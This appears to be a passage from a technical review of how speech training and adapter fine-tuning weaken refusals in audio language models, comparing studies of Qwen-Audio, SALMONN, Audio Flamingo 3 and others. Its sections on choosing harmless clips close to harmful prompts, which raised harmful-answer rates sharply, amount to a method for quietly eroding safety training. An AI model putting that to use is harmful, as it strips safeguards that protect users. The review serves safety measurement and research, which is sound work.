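The rise to 28 is small enough to be noise, but the rise to 170 is far too large. With 520 prompts and this starting rate, the interval would exclude zero only once the count reached about 40.

Both models get the same prompts, so a paired test, which uses only the prompts whose result changed, is more exact. In the most favourable case for finding a difference, the rise from 24 to 28 comes from four prompts whose answers all became harmful. If changes in either direction were equally likely, all four would go the same way one time in eight, so even this case is weak evidence. Repeated attempts don't strengthen it much, because five answers to the same prompt don't count as five independent prompts.

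The standard error covers only the choice of prompts, not differences between training runs. A new random seed changes the adapter's starting weights and the order of the examples, which can change the number of refusals. The counts above come from Roh and colleagues, who trained one model on random samples of a harmless dataset and got 28 harmful answers with a quarter of the data, 15 with half and 170 with three-quarters. They report no repeated seeds, so the jump from 15 to 170 could come from the amount of data, the particular examples or chance in training.

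To measure how much the drift varies between runs, a builder would train several adapters with the same settings and different seeds. If the drift has a standard deviation *s* across *k* runs, the standard error of the average drift is *s*/√*k*. Adding prompts makes each run's measurement more precise but doesn't remove real differences between runs. With only one run at each of two ranks, a builder could easily mistake such a difference for an effect of rank.

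### The minimum record

An evaluator should ask the builder for:

- the exact backbone version, the adapter as a separate file, and the prompt template, system prompt and decoding settings for each run;
- every answer from the backbone in text, the adapted model in text and in speech, and the adapted model in text with the adapter off;
- separate counts of refusals, harmful answers, safe and relevant answers, statements of inability, and off-topic or garbled replies;
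- the judge's instructions and its agreement with human labels on a sample from each run;
- the same counts for a matched set of harmless requests;
- the recordings, the voices used, and a check that the model understood each spoken question;
- the number of prompts and attempts, and the results for each training seed, with at least three seeds for any claim about a training setting.

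## Choosing between an adapter and full fine-tuning

A developer can adapt a backbone to speech by training an adapter or by updating all the backbone's weights. Gong and colleagues froze LLaMA and gave LTU-AS an adapter partly to save computation and partly to limit catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses old abilities as it learns new ones. If models lose refusals the same way they lose other abilities, an adapter should help protect refusals too. No published study appears to have tested this by training one backbone both ways on the same speech data and counting refusals. The closest evidence comes from a comparison of released speech models with their backbones and an experiment that measured general ability instead of refusals.

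### The training of Qwen-Audio and Qwen2-Audio

Alibaba's Qwen-Audio is the clearest example of full fine-tuning in that comparison. Chu, Xu and colleagues (2023) built it by joining the encoder from Whisper-large-v2 to Qwen-7B, a language model with 7.7 billion weights. They first froze Qwen-7B and trained only the encoder, for 500,000 steps on more than 30 audio tasks, which produced Qwen-Audio. They then froze the encoder and trained Qwen-7B for 8,000 steps, which produced the conversational version, Qwen-Audio-Chat. Only this second stage could change how the model answers typed requests.

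The second stage used about 20,000 examples, some with audio and some with text only. At that size, 8,000 steps of 128 examples each would cover the set about 51 times. Chu and colleagues wanted the model to handle both kinds of input in one conversation. They don't mention harmful requests or refusals in the data.

The starting checkpoint matters a great deal. Alibaba released Qwen-7B as a base model, trained to continue text, and as Qwen-7B-Chat, which was also trained to answer users. Chu and colleagues list "Qwen-7B" as the starting point for the language model in both stages and describe its weights as pre-trained. This suggests they used the base model, although "Qwen-7B" could be loose shorthand for the chat version. The released weights could settle this. The first stage left the language model frozen, so its weights in Qwen-Audio should exactly match those of one of the two text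 models, apart from any tokens added for audio.

*Qwen2-Audio Technical Report* (Chu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes the next model, which takes its encoder from Whisper-large-v3 and again uses Qwen-7B as the language model. Training had three stages: pretraining on audio tasks, supervised fine-tuning on instructions, and direct preference optimisation. The report does not specify which weights were trained at each stage, so Qwen2-Audio is a less certain example of full fine-tuning.

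Preference training entered only at the last stage. Each example has an input *x* that includes audio, an answer *y*₊ that human annotators marked as good, and an answer *y*₋ that they marked as bad. The loss for one example is

−log σ( β [ log( *P*(*y*₊ | *x*) / *P*₀(*y*₊ | *x*) ) − log( *P*(*y*₋ | *x*) / *P*₀(*y*₋ | *x*) ) ] )

*P* is the probability under the model being trained, and *P*₀ is the probability under a fixed copy of the model from the start of this stage. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a constant. The loss falls as the good answer gains probability relative to the bad one.

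This stage would teach the model to refuse if the pairs included refusals marked as better than harmful answers. Chu and colleagues credit it with improving factuality and "adherence to desired behavior", but do not mention harmful requests. The fixed copy is the speech model after fine-tuning, so nothing in the loss pulls the weights back towards the original text model.

### Four speech models and their backbones

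Yang and colleagues put their 350 harmful questions to four speech models: Qwen-Audio-Chat, the instruct version of Qwen2-Audio, and both sizes of SALMONN. They also tested the text models that they took to be the backbones, which were Qwen-7B-Chat for the two Qwen models and Vicuna for SALMONN. They used random sampling, so the five answers to a question could differ, and averaged the results of three complete runs.

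In the table, the first figure in each cell is the share of attempts that produced a harmful answer. The second is the share of questions that got at least one harmful answer in five attempts.

| Speech model | Backbone, plain typed question | Speech model, plain typed question | Speech model, spoken question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Audio | 2.17% / 8.10% | 7.47% / 19.71% | 56.65% / 77.24% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 2.17% / 8.10% | 6.59% / 20.95% | 28.11% / 56.67% |
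| SALMONN-7B | 39.96% / 68.19% | 24.00% / 32.76% | 52.06% / 67.33% |
| SALMONN-13B | 21.26% / 48.76% | 38.86% / 45.43% | 68.76% / 75.33% |

On plain typed questions, the two Qwen models gave harmful answers at least three times as often as Qwen-7B-Chat. For the two adapter models, the rate of harmful answers per attempt rose by 17.6 points in SALMONN-13B and fell by 16.0 points in SALMONN-7B.

The spoken questions came with a typed request for detailed steps, so the last column does not show the effect of speech alone. When Yang and colleagues added the same request to the typed questions, SALMONN-7B gave harmful answers in 50.46% of attempts and SALMONN-13B in 62.57%. Speech therefore added 1.6 percentage points for SALMONN-7B and 6.2 for SALMONN-13B, compared with 37 for Qwen-Audio and 17 for Qwen2-Audio.

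The study's headline figure is an average drop in safety of 45 points for the two Qwen models, measured by share of questions. It compares the backbone's results on typed questions with the speech models' results on spoken ones. About 14 of the 45 points already appear when the speech models get typed questions, and only those 14 could be refusal drift as defined here. The other 31 come from the move to audio.

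The two ways of counting also give different results for SALMONN-13B. Its rate of harmful answers rose sharply per attempt but fell slightly, by 3.3 points, per question. The fall is within sampling error for 350 questions, but the rise is much too large to be. The speech model was harmful on about as many questions as Vicuna-13B, but far more consistently. When Vicuna-13B gave any harmful answer to a question, it did so in about 2.2 of the five attempts (5 × 21.26 / 48.76), compared with 4.3 for SALMONN-13B. A user who asks once is therefore more likely to get a harmful answer from SALMONN-13B, while a user who keeps retrying is about as likely to get one from either model.

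### Why the comparison leaves the choice open

Because of several features of the models, these results don't support adapters over full fine-tuning, even though both Qwen models got worse and one of the two adapter models improved.

Vicuna's developers never trained it for safety, so it had few refusals to lose, and irrelevant replies lowered SALMONN-7B's rate of harmful answers. Yang and colleagues compared the openings of answers to spoken questions and found that SALMONN-7B began harmful and safe answers with mostly the same words, so it seems to have tried to answer nearly everything. Qwen2-Audio's safe answers, by contrast, were mainly explicit refusals, such as those beginning "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". Qwen-Audio and SALMONN-13B resembled SALMONN-7B, so the share of safe answers was a poor measure of refusals even for a fully fine-tuned model.

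The Qwen results have a separate problem with the baseline. Yang and colleagues conclude that training on audio diluted the safety alignment of Qwen-7B-Chat, but if Qwen-Audio began from base Qwen-7B, it never had that alignment. Qwen-7B-Chat and Qwen-Audio-Chat would then have been trained separately from the same base model, and the gap between them would reflect differences in their instruction training rather than drift. The same doubt applies to Qwen2-Audio. For a model that began from the base, a better baseline would be base Qwen-7B fine-tuned on only the text part of the audio model's instruction data.

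The models also differ in ways that could matter more than the choice between an adapter and full fine-tuning. Chu and colleagues mixed text-only instructions into the training of Qwen-Audio-Chat, while SALMONN's adapter was trained on audio examples throughout. Unlike SALMONN, Qwen2-Audio had preference training. The backbones, the amount of data and the length of training differed too.

Yang and colleagues also plotted the models' internal representations of harmful questions and harmless counterparts. For Qwen-Audio, the two groups were fairly distinct in text but mixed together in speech. For Qwen2-Audio, some separation remained in speech, but it was narrower. The groups overlapped for both SALMONN and Vicuna. These plots reduce thousands of dimensions to two, so they are only suggestive, but they fit the finding that the Qwen models lost more safety with spoken questions than with typed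 ones.

### Text ability under both methods

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Textual Capability Degradation in Speech LLMs via Parameter Importance Analysis*, compared adapters and full fine-tuning on the same backbones, LLaMA-3.2-1B and LLaMA-3.1-8B. They used the design of LLaMA-Omni, a speech model with a separate encoder and connector. They trained the models on two collections of spoken requests with text answers. One was a spoken version of Alpaca, the collection that weakened refusals in the text experiments by Qi and colleagues.

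They first estimated how much each weight matters to the model's text ability. The importance of a weight θᵢ is the change in the model's loss *L* when that weight becomes zero:

*I*ᵢ = | *L*(θ) − *L*(θ with θᵢ = 0) | ≈ | (∂*L*/∂θᵢ) θᵢ |

The approximation on the right avoids a separate run for each of several billion weights. To test the approximation, Wang and colleagues removed the top 3% of weights from the 8B speech model, and its perplexity on text rose from 3.12 to about 260,000. Perplexity rose only to 3.19 when they removed the bottom 3%, and to 5.47 when they removed a random 3%.

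Wang and colleagues then looked at where the important weights were. After full fine-tuning on speech, importance in the 1B model peaked in much earlier layers than before. In the 8B model, the pattern across layers kept its shape, but importance fell in every layer. Within each matrix, the important weights clustered along certain rows and columns. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that text ability has a low-rank structure that an adapter's update would suit.

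They tried two ways of limiting the change. One was an adapter on all attention and feed-forward matrices, with a rank of 8 for the smaller model and 16 for the larger, and α set to twice the rank. The other trained all the weights but slowed down the layers that mattered most for text. It multiplied the learning rate of layer *i* by

1 − 0.4 × (*I*ᵢ − *I*min) / (*I*max − *I*min)

where *I*ᵢ is now the total importance of the layer. The least important layer trained at the normal rate and the most important at 60% of it.

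The table gives the accuracy of the 8B model on two sets of general-knowledge questions.

| Training | Llama Questions, typed | Llama Questions, spoken | Web Questions, typed | Web Questions, spoken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (text model) | 84.7% | – | 58.7% | – |
| Full fine-tuning | 80.0% | 72.0% | 55.7% | 38.7% |
| Full, layer-wise rates | 81.3% | 73.3% | 57.6% | 39.6% |
| Adapter, rank 16 | 81.0% | 75.0% | 56.7% | 42.9% |

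The adapter and layer-wise learning rates both beat ordinary full fine-tuning on every measure. Layer-wise rates preserved typed answers slightly better, and the adapter did better on spoken ones. Results for the 1B model were much the same.

The adapter's advantage in text is small. The Llama Questions scores appear to come from a 300-question test, where one point equals three questions. Wang and colleagues do not report repeated training runs, so a gap this small could easily be noise. The 4.2-point gain on spoken Web Questions is more convincing, and it also makes it unlikely that the adapter kept its text ability just by learning less about speech.

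The advantage may also depend on rank. With a rank-24 adapter, typed accuracy fell to 79.3% and 54.7%, slightly below full fine-tuning on both tests. A rank-8 adapter scored 81.3% and 56.3%. Full fine-tuning can make any change that an adapter can, so the poor result at rank 24 must come from how the training went, or from chance.

The learning rate is one likely influence on how adapters and full fine-tuning compare. Wang and colleagues kept LLaMA-Omni's original settings except where they describe a change, so both methods seem to have used the same rate, which may not suit both. In experiments on text models, *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) found that full fine-tuning causes severe forgetting when the rate is too high, whereas adapter training often converges slowly when it is too low. The layer-wise method also lowers the average rate, which might account for part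 of its benefit. A run with one reduced rate for every layer would have tested that.

None of these experiments counted refusals, and the importance scores may not show which weights matter for refusing, because Wang and colleagues computed them from ordinary dialogue. A weight that matters only when someone asks for something harmful could score close to zero, and the layer-wise method would then do little to protect it. Their models are still worth testing for refusals. Wang and colleagues list the released LLaMA-Omni as fully fine-tuned, and Foo and Lee excluded that model because it refused almost nothing. An easy first test would be to ask the four versions in the table the same typed harmful questions.

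### Recipes from 2026

Recent developers have combined the two methods or found other ways to preserve the text model. Alibaba used both in its transcription model Qwen-Audio-3.1-ASR, adding the adapter only after long direct training of the backbone. The encoder and connector kept training alongside the adapter. Reinforcement learning followed, with rewards for accurate transcripts and speaker labels. Most of the opportunity for drift had passed before the adapter was added, so the recipe gives no evidence that adapters preserve refusals.

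For its voice assistant, described in *Qwen-Audio-3.1-Realtime* (2026), Alibaba first reconciles the weights of the audio-trained backbone with those of the source text model, and then starts supervised fine-tuning. The method comes from earlier work. Alibaba's Tongyi Fun Team gives the details for a related model in *Fun-Audio-Chat Technical Report* (2025). The team fully fine-tuned the backbone at a high learning rate and then averaged it with the original:

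*M* = *m* *M*₁ + (1 − *m*) *M*₀ = *M*₀ + *m* (*M*₁ − *M*₀)

*M*₀ is the original weights, *M*₁ is the weights after speech training, and *m* is 0.5. After merging, the team fine-tuned the model at a tenth of the earlier learning rate and then applied preference training.

The right-hand form shows that the merge keeps the original model and halves the update. Halving an adapter's scaling factor does the same to an adapted backbone. This step restored much of SALMONN's ability to follow instructions but made its transcription somewhat worse. The further fine-tuning in the Fun-Audio-Chat recipe may recover speech ability lost in the merge, but it could also restart the drift.

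The 8B version of Fun-Audio-Chat refused 98.65% of spoken requests from AdvBench, a standard set of harmful instructions, and the 30B version refused 99.23%. These figures are hard to interpret without results for the text backbones. AdvBench also seems to be an easy test, since MiniCPM-o 2.6 refused 97.69% of the same requests but well under half of those in the speech test by Pan and colleagues.

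*Qwen-Audio-3.1-Realtime* adds a second safeguard, a form of distillation. The speech model receives a spoken request and generates an answer. A text model is given the same request in writing and computes probabilities for the next token at each point in that answer. Training moves the speech model's probabilities towards the text model's. If the spoken requests included harmful ones, a text model that refuses them would pass its refusals on to the speech model. Alibaba says the purpose is to transfer knowledge, reasoning, instruction following and decisions about tools, and does not mention refusals.

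The finished assistant handled 95.0% of the spoken prompts in Do-Not-Answer safely, up from 91.8% for the previous version. In English conversations designed to wear down its safeguards, attacks succeeded 23.5% of the time, down from 63.5%. Alibaba compares the assistant with other releases and rival systems, but not with its text backbone. It also cautions that comparisons between releases do not isolate the effect of any one part of the training.

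Nvidia's Audex shows that training the whole model can preserve most of its text ability if the developer can train on enough text data. In *Unified Audio Intelligence Without Regressing on Text Intelligence*, Kong, Lee and colleagues (2026) first trained the connector and the embeddings for new audio tokens, then unfroze the whole backbone. Their dataset contains 478 billion tokens, of which 303 billion are text-only instruction data of the same kind used to train the original text model. After the audio stages, they applied reinforcement learning on text alone.

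Audex scored below its text backbone on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge (78.9% against 79.8%), and on IFBench, a test of following precise instructions (77.8% against 82.9%). The largest of the three gaps was in finding a fact hidden in a million tokens of text, where Audex scored 83.4% and the backbone 99.0%. Kong and colleagues contrast these mostly small losses with that of Qwen3-Omni, which scored 73.7% on a mathematics competition where its text counterpart scored 85.0%. They group IFBench with another test under the heading "alignment", but neither test measures refusals of harmful requests.

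The order of training may matter more for refusals than the text data does. Audex's IFBench score was 52.4% after the audio stages and rose to 77.8% after the text-only reinforcement learning, which included training on human preferences. Kong and colleagues started from a version of the backbone that had not yet had that training. Most builders start from a finished chat model and add speech last, so they would need another safety stage to restore any refusals lost along the way. Audex's audio scores changed little during the text-only stage, which suggests that developers can put safety training after speech training without losing much speech ability.

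A builder can also leave the backbone unchanged. *Symbiotic Architecture for Post-Hoc Audio Extension of Frozen Language Models* (2026) describes an audio encoder that writes directly into the stored values that the backbone uses to refer back to earlier tokens. Text-only performance stays exactly the same, and for compact models the audio results approach those of a fine-tuned reference. As with any frozen backbone, it is unclear whether the model's refusals carry over to spoken requests.

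An adapter is currently the better default for a team with a modest budget, mainly because the team can remove it, reduce its strength or test the model without it. Kong and colleagues trained Audex on 512 H100 processors, and few teams can repeat a backbone's instruction training alongside the speech data. But nobody has shown that an adapter preserves more refusals than full fine-tuning at equal speech ability, so a team that chooses an adapter still has to measure how many refusals the model loses.

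### A fair comparison

A fair test would start from one chat model that reliably refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones. Every version would use the same encoder, the same initial connector, the same speech data in the same order and the same prompt template. No version would get text-only instructions or preference training, because either could hide the drift. The researchers would train:

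- the connector alone, with the backbone frozen;
- the connector and an adapter;
- the connector and all the backbone's weights;
- an adapter, and separately all the weights, on typed transcripts of the same requests.

In the frozen version, refusals of typed requests can't change, so any drop in refusals of spoken requests must come from the audio input. The transcript versions would show how much drift the training answers cause without any sound. They make sense only for data such as spoken questions with text answers, because with transcription data the model would just copy its input.

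The researchers would choose the learning rate for each method separately, using only its speech results, because choosing it by the refusal rate would bias the comparison. They would also save the models at regular intervals and compare them at equal speech ability. For example, if full fine-tuning reached 70% accuracy on spoken questions after 2,000 steps and the adapter after 5,000, they would compare those two checkpoints. If they compared the models after the same number of steps instead, the one that had learned less about speech might look safer only because its backbone had changed less.

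A further test, which needs no new training, would separate the effect of the update's form from the effect of its size. Researchers would multiply each trained method's change to the backbone by a factor between 0 and 1, as the Fun-Audio-Chat merge does with 0.5, and measure refusals and speech accuracy at each setting. If the adapter keeps more refusals than full fine-tuning at every level of speech accuracy, the low-rank form itself probably helps. If both methods keep the same number, a builder could get the same protection from full fine-tuning by shrinking the update. Speech accuracy will fall somewhat with both methods, because the connector learned to work with the full-strength update.

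The number of training runs limits how small a difference such a test can detect. Suppose refusal rates vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 5 points. With three runs per method, the standard error of the difference is 5 × √(2/3), or 4.1 points, and the difference would have to exceed about 11 points to be statistically significant at the usual 95% level. With ten runs per method, a difference of about 5 points would be enough. Ten full fine-tuning runs of an 8B model are expensive, so it would be sensible to run many seeds on a 1B model first and then check the result with a few runs on the 8B model.

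## What harmless adapter training did to refusals in three audio models

Roh and colleagues ran the most direct published test of how adapter training affects refusals in audio models. They trained adapters on harmless recordings in three models and gave each model the same harmful spoken requests before and after training. Comparing each model with itself avoids many of the problems of comparing SALMONN with Qwen-Audio. In the worst case, the rate of harmful answers rose from 4.62% to 87.12%.

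However, the developers of all three speech models had already trained them on audio, so the starting rates include any loss of refusals from that training. The experiment resembles a company fine-tuning a released audio model on its own recordings. It differs from Tang and colleagues' work on SALMONN, which added an adapter to a text model that had never processed sound.

### The models and their adapters

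The models were Nvidia's Audio Flamingo 3, Moonshot AI's Kimi-Audio and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Omni, each with a backbone of about 7 billion weights. All three take their speech encoders from the Whisper family but treat the output differently. Audio Flamingo 3 passes it through a two-layer connector. Kimi-Audio has two encoders, one of which reduces speech to a limited set of codes and loses detail about the speaker. Roh and colleagues describe Qwen2.5-Omni as passing Whisper's output to the backbone unchanged.

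The researchers froze the encoders and trained adapters only in the backbone. In Audio Flamingo 3 and Kimi-Audio, the adapters covered all the attention and feed-forward matrices. In Qwen2.5-Omni, they covered every linear layer of the part that generates text.

| Model | Rank | α | Learning rate | Passes over the data | Batch size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 16 | 32 | 0.00002 | 3 | 8 |
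| Kimi-Audio | 16 | 32 | 0.0002 | 5 | 16 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 8 | 16 | 0.0001 | 3 | 8 |

The scaling factor was 2 in every case, but the rank, learning rate and number of passes through the training data differed, so differences between the models don't show the effect of rank. Kimi-Audio, which had the worst result, was trained with the same rank as Audio Flamingo 3 but ten times the learning rate. Kim and colleagues found that the learning rate strongly affects the loss of safety in text models, so it may explain part of the gap between these two models. Roh and colleagues didn't try full fine-tuning, so their results can't show whether adapters do less damage than full fine-tuning.

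### Training and test data

Most of the results come from SD-QA, a set of 6,083 factual questions that native speakers recorded in 11 English accents. The answers are very short. For example, the answer to "When was the polio vaccine developed?" is "1955". Three other collections provided a check:

- GC Accents has 600 factual questions, each in 11 synthetic accents.
- MMSU has 3,000 multiple-choice questions with one-letter answers.
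- MELD, from a larger collection called Audio-Reasoner-CoTA, has answers that include reasoning steps.

For the test, Roh and colleagues used a single Google text-to-speech system to turn two sets of harmful prompts into speech. The first was the 520 requests in AdvBench, and the second was 939 prompts in five categories. They call the second set SafetyBench, but this seems to be a mistake. Both the total and the count in each category match the dataset that Wang, Li and colleagues published in *Do-Not-Answer* (2023), while *SafetyBench* (2023) is a multiple-choice test, with 11,435 questions according to *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026).

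The mix-up matters because refusing is only one of the safe ways to respond to Do-Not-Answer questions. Wang, Li and colleagues also count an answer as safe if it challenges the question's premise or gives general advice with a suitable disclaimer. Some questions ask for medical or legal advice, and others treat the chatbot as a person. AdvBench is therefore the better guide to refusals.

Neither test included typed prompts, so the study can't show whether the models also became less likely to refuse harmful requests in text.

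### Choosing clips by their distance from harmful requests

Roh and colleagues expected training to weaken refusals most when it used harmless clips that an encoder represents much like harmful requests. Training on such clips would teach the backbone to comply with similar inputs, and the backbone had no audio safety training to counteract this.

To measure similarity, they averaged an encoder's vectors over each clip to get a single vector, called an embedding. The distance between a harmless clip's embedding *b* and a harmful prompt's embedding *h* is

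*d*(*b*, *h*) = 1 − (*b* · *h*) / (‖*b*‖ ‖*h*‖)

Each clip's score was the distance between its embedding and that of the nearest harmful prompt. This distance is zero if the two embeddings point in the same direction. Roh and colleagues trained each model on the closest 25%, 50% or 75% of the clips, and on random samples of the same sizes.

The experiments used four kinds of embedding, only to choose which clips went into the training set. The training input was always audio. The first kind came from the model's own encoder. The second came from a text model that read the transcripts, so it reflected only the wording. The third came from WavLM, a speech network whose vectors mostly reflect the voice and recording conditions. The fourth came from Whisper-Large-v3 and reflects both wording and sound.

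The clips closest to harmful prompts by sound look innocent. One was the polio question, whose nearest harmful prompt asked how to hack into a corporate network. "What language is spoken in Monaco?" was among the most distant clips. The text embedding gave more intuitive matches, such as pairing a factual question about the 9/11 attackers with a request about terrorist infiltration. A filter for sensitive topics would miss many of the clips that are closest to harmful prompts in the audio embeddings.

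The audio distances may reflect the voice more than the request. Some GC Accents clips had a distance of 0.000 from harmful prompts on unrelated subjects. Both the clips and the prompts were synthetic speech. Roh and colleagues acknowledge that closeness may partly reflect a similar style of speech, because one system voiced all the harmful prompts.

### Harmful answers before and after training

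The table gives harmful-answer rates on AdvBench. The three figures in a cell are for training on 25%, 50% and 75% of SD-QA.

| Clips used for training | Audio Flamingo 3 | Kimi-Audio | Qwen2.5-Omni |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting rate) | 7.69% | 4.62% | 0.19% |
| Random | 13.85 / 18.27 / 24.62% | 5.38 / 2.88 / 32.69% | 5.19 / 12.31 / 10.96% |
| Closest, own encoder | 14.81 / 18.85 / 19.23% | 58.08 / 30.00 / 34.62% | 30.09 / 37.69 / 8.59% |
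| Closest, wording | 20.19 / 14.23 / 32.12% | 87.12 / 27.50 / 16.92% | 9.42 / 12.50 / 2.69% |
| Closest, voice | 2.88 / 2.88 / 3.65% | 34.62 / 1.54 / 19.23% | 23.46 / 23.27 / 2.50% |
| Closest, wording and sound | 21.35 / 24.42 / 23.08% | 33.08 / 7.31 / 4.68% | Same as own encoder |
| Farthest, wording | 3.27 / 3.27 / 2.31% | 3.27 / 0.19 / 0.77% | 5.19 / 9.62 / 1.73% |
| Farthest, voice | 5.96 / 1.73 / 1.35% | 2.12 / 21.54 / 8.18% | 10.77 / 6.54 / 1.73% |

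Adapter training on randomly chosen harmless clips can clearly raise the rate of harmful answers. It did so at all three sample sizes in Audio Flamingo 3 and Qwen2.5-Omni. Qwen2.5-Omni gave one harmful answer in 520 before training and between 27 and 64 in 520 afterward. In Kimi-Audio, only the largest random sample raised the rate substantially.

Closeness to harmful prompts mattered most in the smallest training sets. Training on the closest 25% of clips weakened refusals more than training on a random sample in 10 of 11 comparisons, but with 75% of clips this happened in only 2 of 11. Across all sizes, the farthest clips weakened refusals less than random ones in 15 of 18 comparisons. These results support using distance as a rough guide to risk, although each group of comparisons relies on the same few random samples.

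The individual results are erratic and do not change steadily with the amount of data. Audio Flamingo 3 gave harmful answers to 24.62% of requests after training on a random 75% of the clips, 3.65% after training on the closest 75% by voice, and 1.35% after training on the farthest 75% by voice, even though any two of these sets share at least two-thirds of their clips. Closeness in voice would not explain these results, because the closest set should then have done more damage than the random one. Roh and colleagues report only one run for each condition, so differences in random seed could account for much of the variation.

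The 87.12% result also didn't hold when the training clips had background noise. Roh and colleagues added café noise to the same clips, kept the questions and answers unchanged, and retrained Kimi-Audio. The rate was 0.96%, lower than before any training. With traffic noise, it was 18.46%. Roh and colleagues suggest that the background voices in the café made the clips less like the single-voice harmful prompts. That is plausible, but chance in training could also have contributed. In either case, a builder shouldn't treat 87% as typical.

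The choice of dataset also made a large difference. Qwen2.5-Omni's rate stayed below 2% after training on close clips from GC Accents or MMSU, though it had reached 37.69% with SD-QA. Audio Flamingo 3 reached 25.38% with GC Accents but stayed slightly below its starting rate with MMSU. Kimi-Audio reached 71.15% with MMSU, even though every answer in that dataset is a single letter.

Training on MELD barely changed the AdvBench rate in the two models that Roh and colleagues tried, Audio Flamingo 3 and Qwen2.5-Omni. They credit the reasoning steps in MELD's answers, and give an example in which Qwen2.5-Omni began to comply and then held back on ethical grounds. But training on MMSU, whose answers have no such reasoning, had almost as little effect on both models, so something else may explain MELD's small effect.

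Differences between the models were much smaller on Do-Not-Answer. The highest rates were 26.84% for Kimi-Audio (up from 14.16%), 24.71% for Audio Flamingo 3 (up from 11.71%) and 24.92% for Qwen2.5-Omni (up from 3.41%). The version of Kimi-Audio that scored 87.12% on AdvBench scored 26.30% here. One likely reason for the gap is that Roh and colleagues seem to have used the AdvBench prompts both to select clips and to test the models. Do-Not-Answer is a better measure of the effect on harmful questions that weren't used to select clips.

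Foo and Lee list the same backbone, Qwen2.5-7B, for Audio Flamingo 3 and Qwen2.5-Omni, but before adapter training one model gave 40 harmful answers and the other gave 1. The gap presumably comes from what the two developers did to the backbone afterwards, which could include speech training, safety training or both.

### Training on the same questions as text

Roh and colleagues also trained two of the models on transcripts of the clips closest in wording to harmful prompts, to separate the effect of sound from that of the questions and answers. They kept the adapter settings and the number of training steps the same. They left out Kimi-Audio because its training code requires audio. The harmful test prompts were still spoken.

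With 25% of the data, text training lowered Audio Flamingo 3's AdvBench rate from 7.69% to 2.12%, while audio training raised it to 20.19%. But in Qwen2.5-Omni, text training did more harm, with a rate of 16.35% compared with 9.42% for audio training.

The Audio Flamingo 3 result is fairly strong evidence that audio input can matter in itself. With the same questions and adapter settings, text training lowered the AdvBench rate at all three sizes, while audio training raised it. Similarly, training SALMONN on typed stories barely changed how it responded to recordings. Text training may still have weakened Audio Flamingo 3's refusals of typed requests, which Roh and colleagues did not test.

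They attribute the difference between the models to how audio reaches the backbone. In their account, Audio Flamingo 3's connector compresses audio into a region far from the text on which the backbone learned to refuse. Audio training can then erode refusals in that region, while text training does not affect them. In Qwen2.5-Omni, audio and text occupy overlapping regions, so both kinds of training affect the same refusals.

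The evidence for this account is thin. It comes from two models, and Qwen2.5-Omni's learning rate was five times the other's, which might be why text training harmed one model and not the other. Qwen2.5-Omni's audio may not reach the backbone unchanged either, since Foo and Lee ran one of their tests on a projector between its encoder and backbone. The gap between text and audio training in Qwen2.5-Omni was also small, at 85 harmful answers against 49, and training sets that largely overlapped produced bigger gaps in Audio Flamingo 3.

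### The refusal signal inside the backbone

Roh and colleagues then measured how the backbone's internal tendency to refuse had changed. At each of its 28 layers, they computed a refusal direction from the original model's activations at the last input token, comparing the AdvBench prompts that it had refused with those it had answered. They scaled it to length 1, which gives a vector *r*, and calculated the signal for a prompt with activations *a* as

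*s* = *a* · *r*

They averaged this over all 520 prompts and repeated the measurement after training, still using the direction from the original model. In both Audio Flamingo 3 and Qwen2.5-Omni, the signal rose steeply in layers 20 to 26 before training, and audio training removed most of it. The table gives approximate values at layer 26 for models trained on the clips closest in wording.

| Model and training | Refusal signal | Harmful-answer rate |
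|---|---|---|
| Audio Flamingo 3, original | 186 | 7.69% |
| Audio Flamingo 3, audio, 25% | 34 | 20.19% |
| Audio Flamingo 3, audio, 75% | 8 | 32.12% |
| Audio Flamingo 3, text, 25% | Close to original | 2.12% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni, original | 310 | 0.19% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni, audio, 25% | 37 | 9.42% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni, text, 25% | 42 | 16.35% |

In these runs of Audio Flamingo 3, versions with a weaker signal gave harmful answers more often. The pattern is less consistent in Qwen2.5-Omni. Roh and colleagues say that text training suppressed its signal more than audio training did, which fits the higher rate of harmful answers after text training. At 25%, however, the text-trained version kept slightly more of the signal than the audio-trained version and still gave harmful answers more often.

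The direction for Qwen2.5-Omni is also unreliable, because the original model answered only one of the 520 prompts. The average for the answered group is just the activations for that prompt, so the direction reflects everything that set that prompt apart, including its subject and wording, as well as whatever led the model to answer it. Audio Flamingo 3 answered 40 prompts, which makes its direction more reliable. But for both models, the refused group contains all answers that were not harmful, even those that were not refusals.

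The signal fell much further than the share of harmless answers did. Audio Flamingo 3 lost about 96% of the signal after training on 75% of the clips, yet 68% of its answers were still harmless. Qwen2.5-Omni lost 88% after audio training on 25% of the clips, and over 90% of its answers were harmless. Perhaps these models could still refuse without much of the signal, or many of the harmless answers may not have been refusals. A model trained on answers like "1955" may give short replies that neither decline a request nor help with it.

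The collapse also does not prove that losing the signal caused the harmful answers. To test that, Roh and colleagues would have had to restore the signal and check whether refusals returned. Foo and Lee found that removing a clear signal from a layer can have little effect on refusal.

Roh and colleagues conclude that the trained models still recognise harmful requests but no longer refuse them. They point out that the frozen encoder produces the same vectors as before, but that guarantees only that the backbone gets the same input. The backbone has to work out that a request is harmful, and the adapter changes the backbone.

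### Reasoning after training

The extra harmful answers might have been a symptom of general damage from adapter training. To check, Roh and colleagues tested one trained version of each model on spoken questions from Big-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks.

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Rise in AdvBench rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 52.5% | 48.5% | 16.73 points |
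| Kimi-Audio | 63.7% | 58.4% | 60.96 points |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 59.5% | 60.2% | 29.90 points |

The researchers describe the changes in accuracy as slight, but each of the four tasks has two possible answers, so guessing would score about 50%. Audio Flamingo 3 was already close to that level before training, so its scores can't show whether its reasoning survived. Kimi-Audio lost more than a third of its margin over guessing, and its accuracy on one logic task, Web of Lies, fell from 68.0% to 51.6%. Only the Qwen2.5-Omni results are good evidence that a model can lose refusals while its reasoning stays intact.

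### Safer clips and a system prompt

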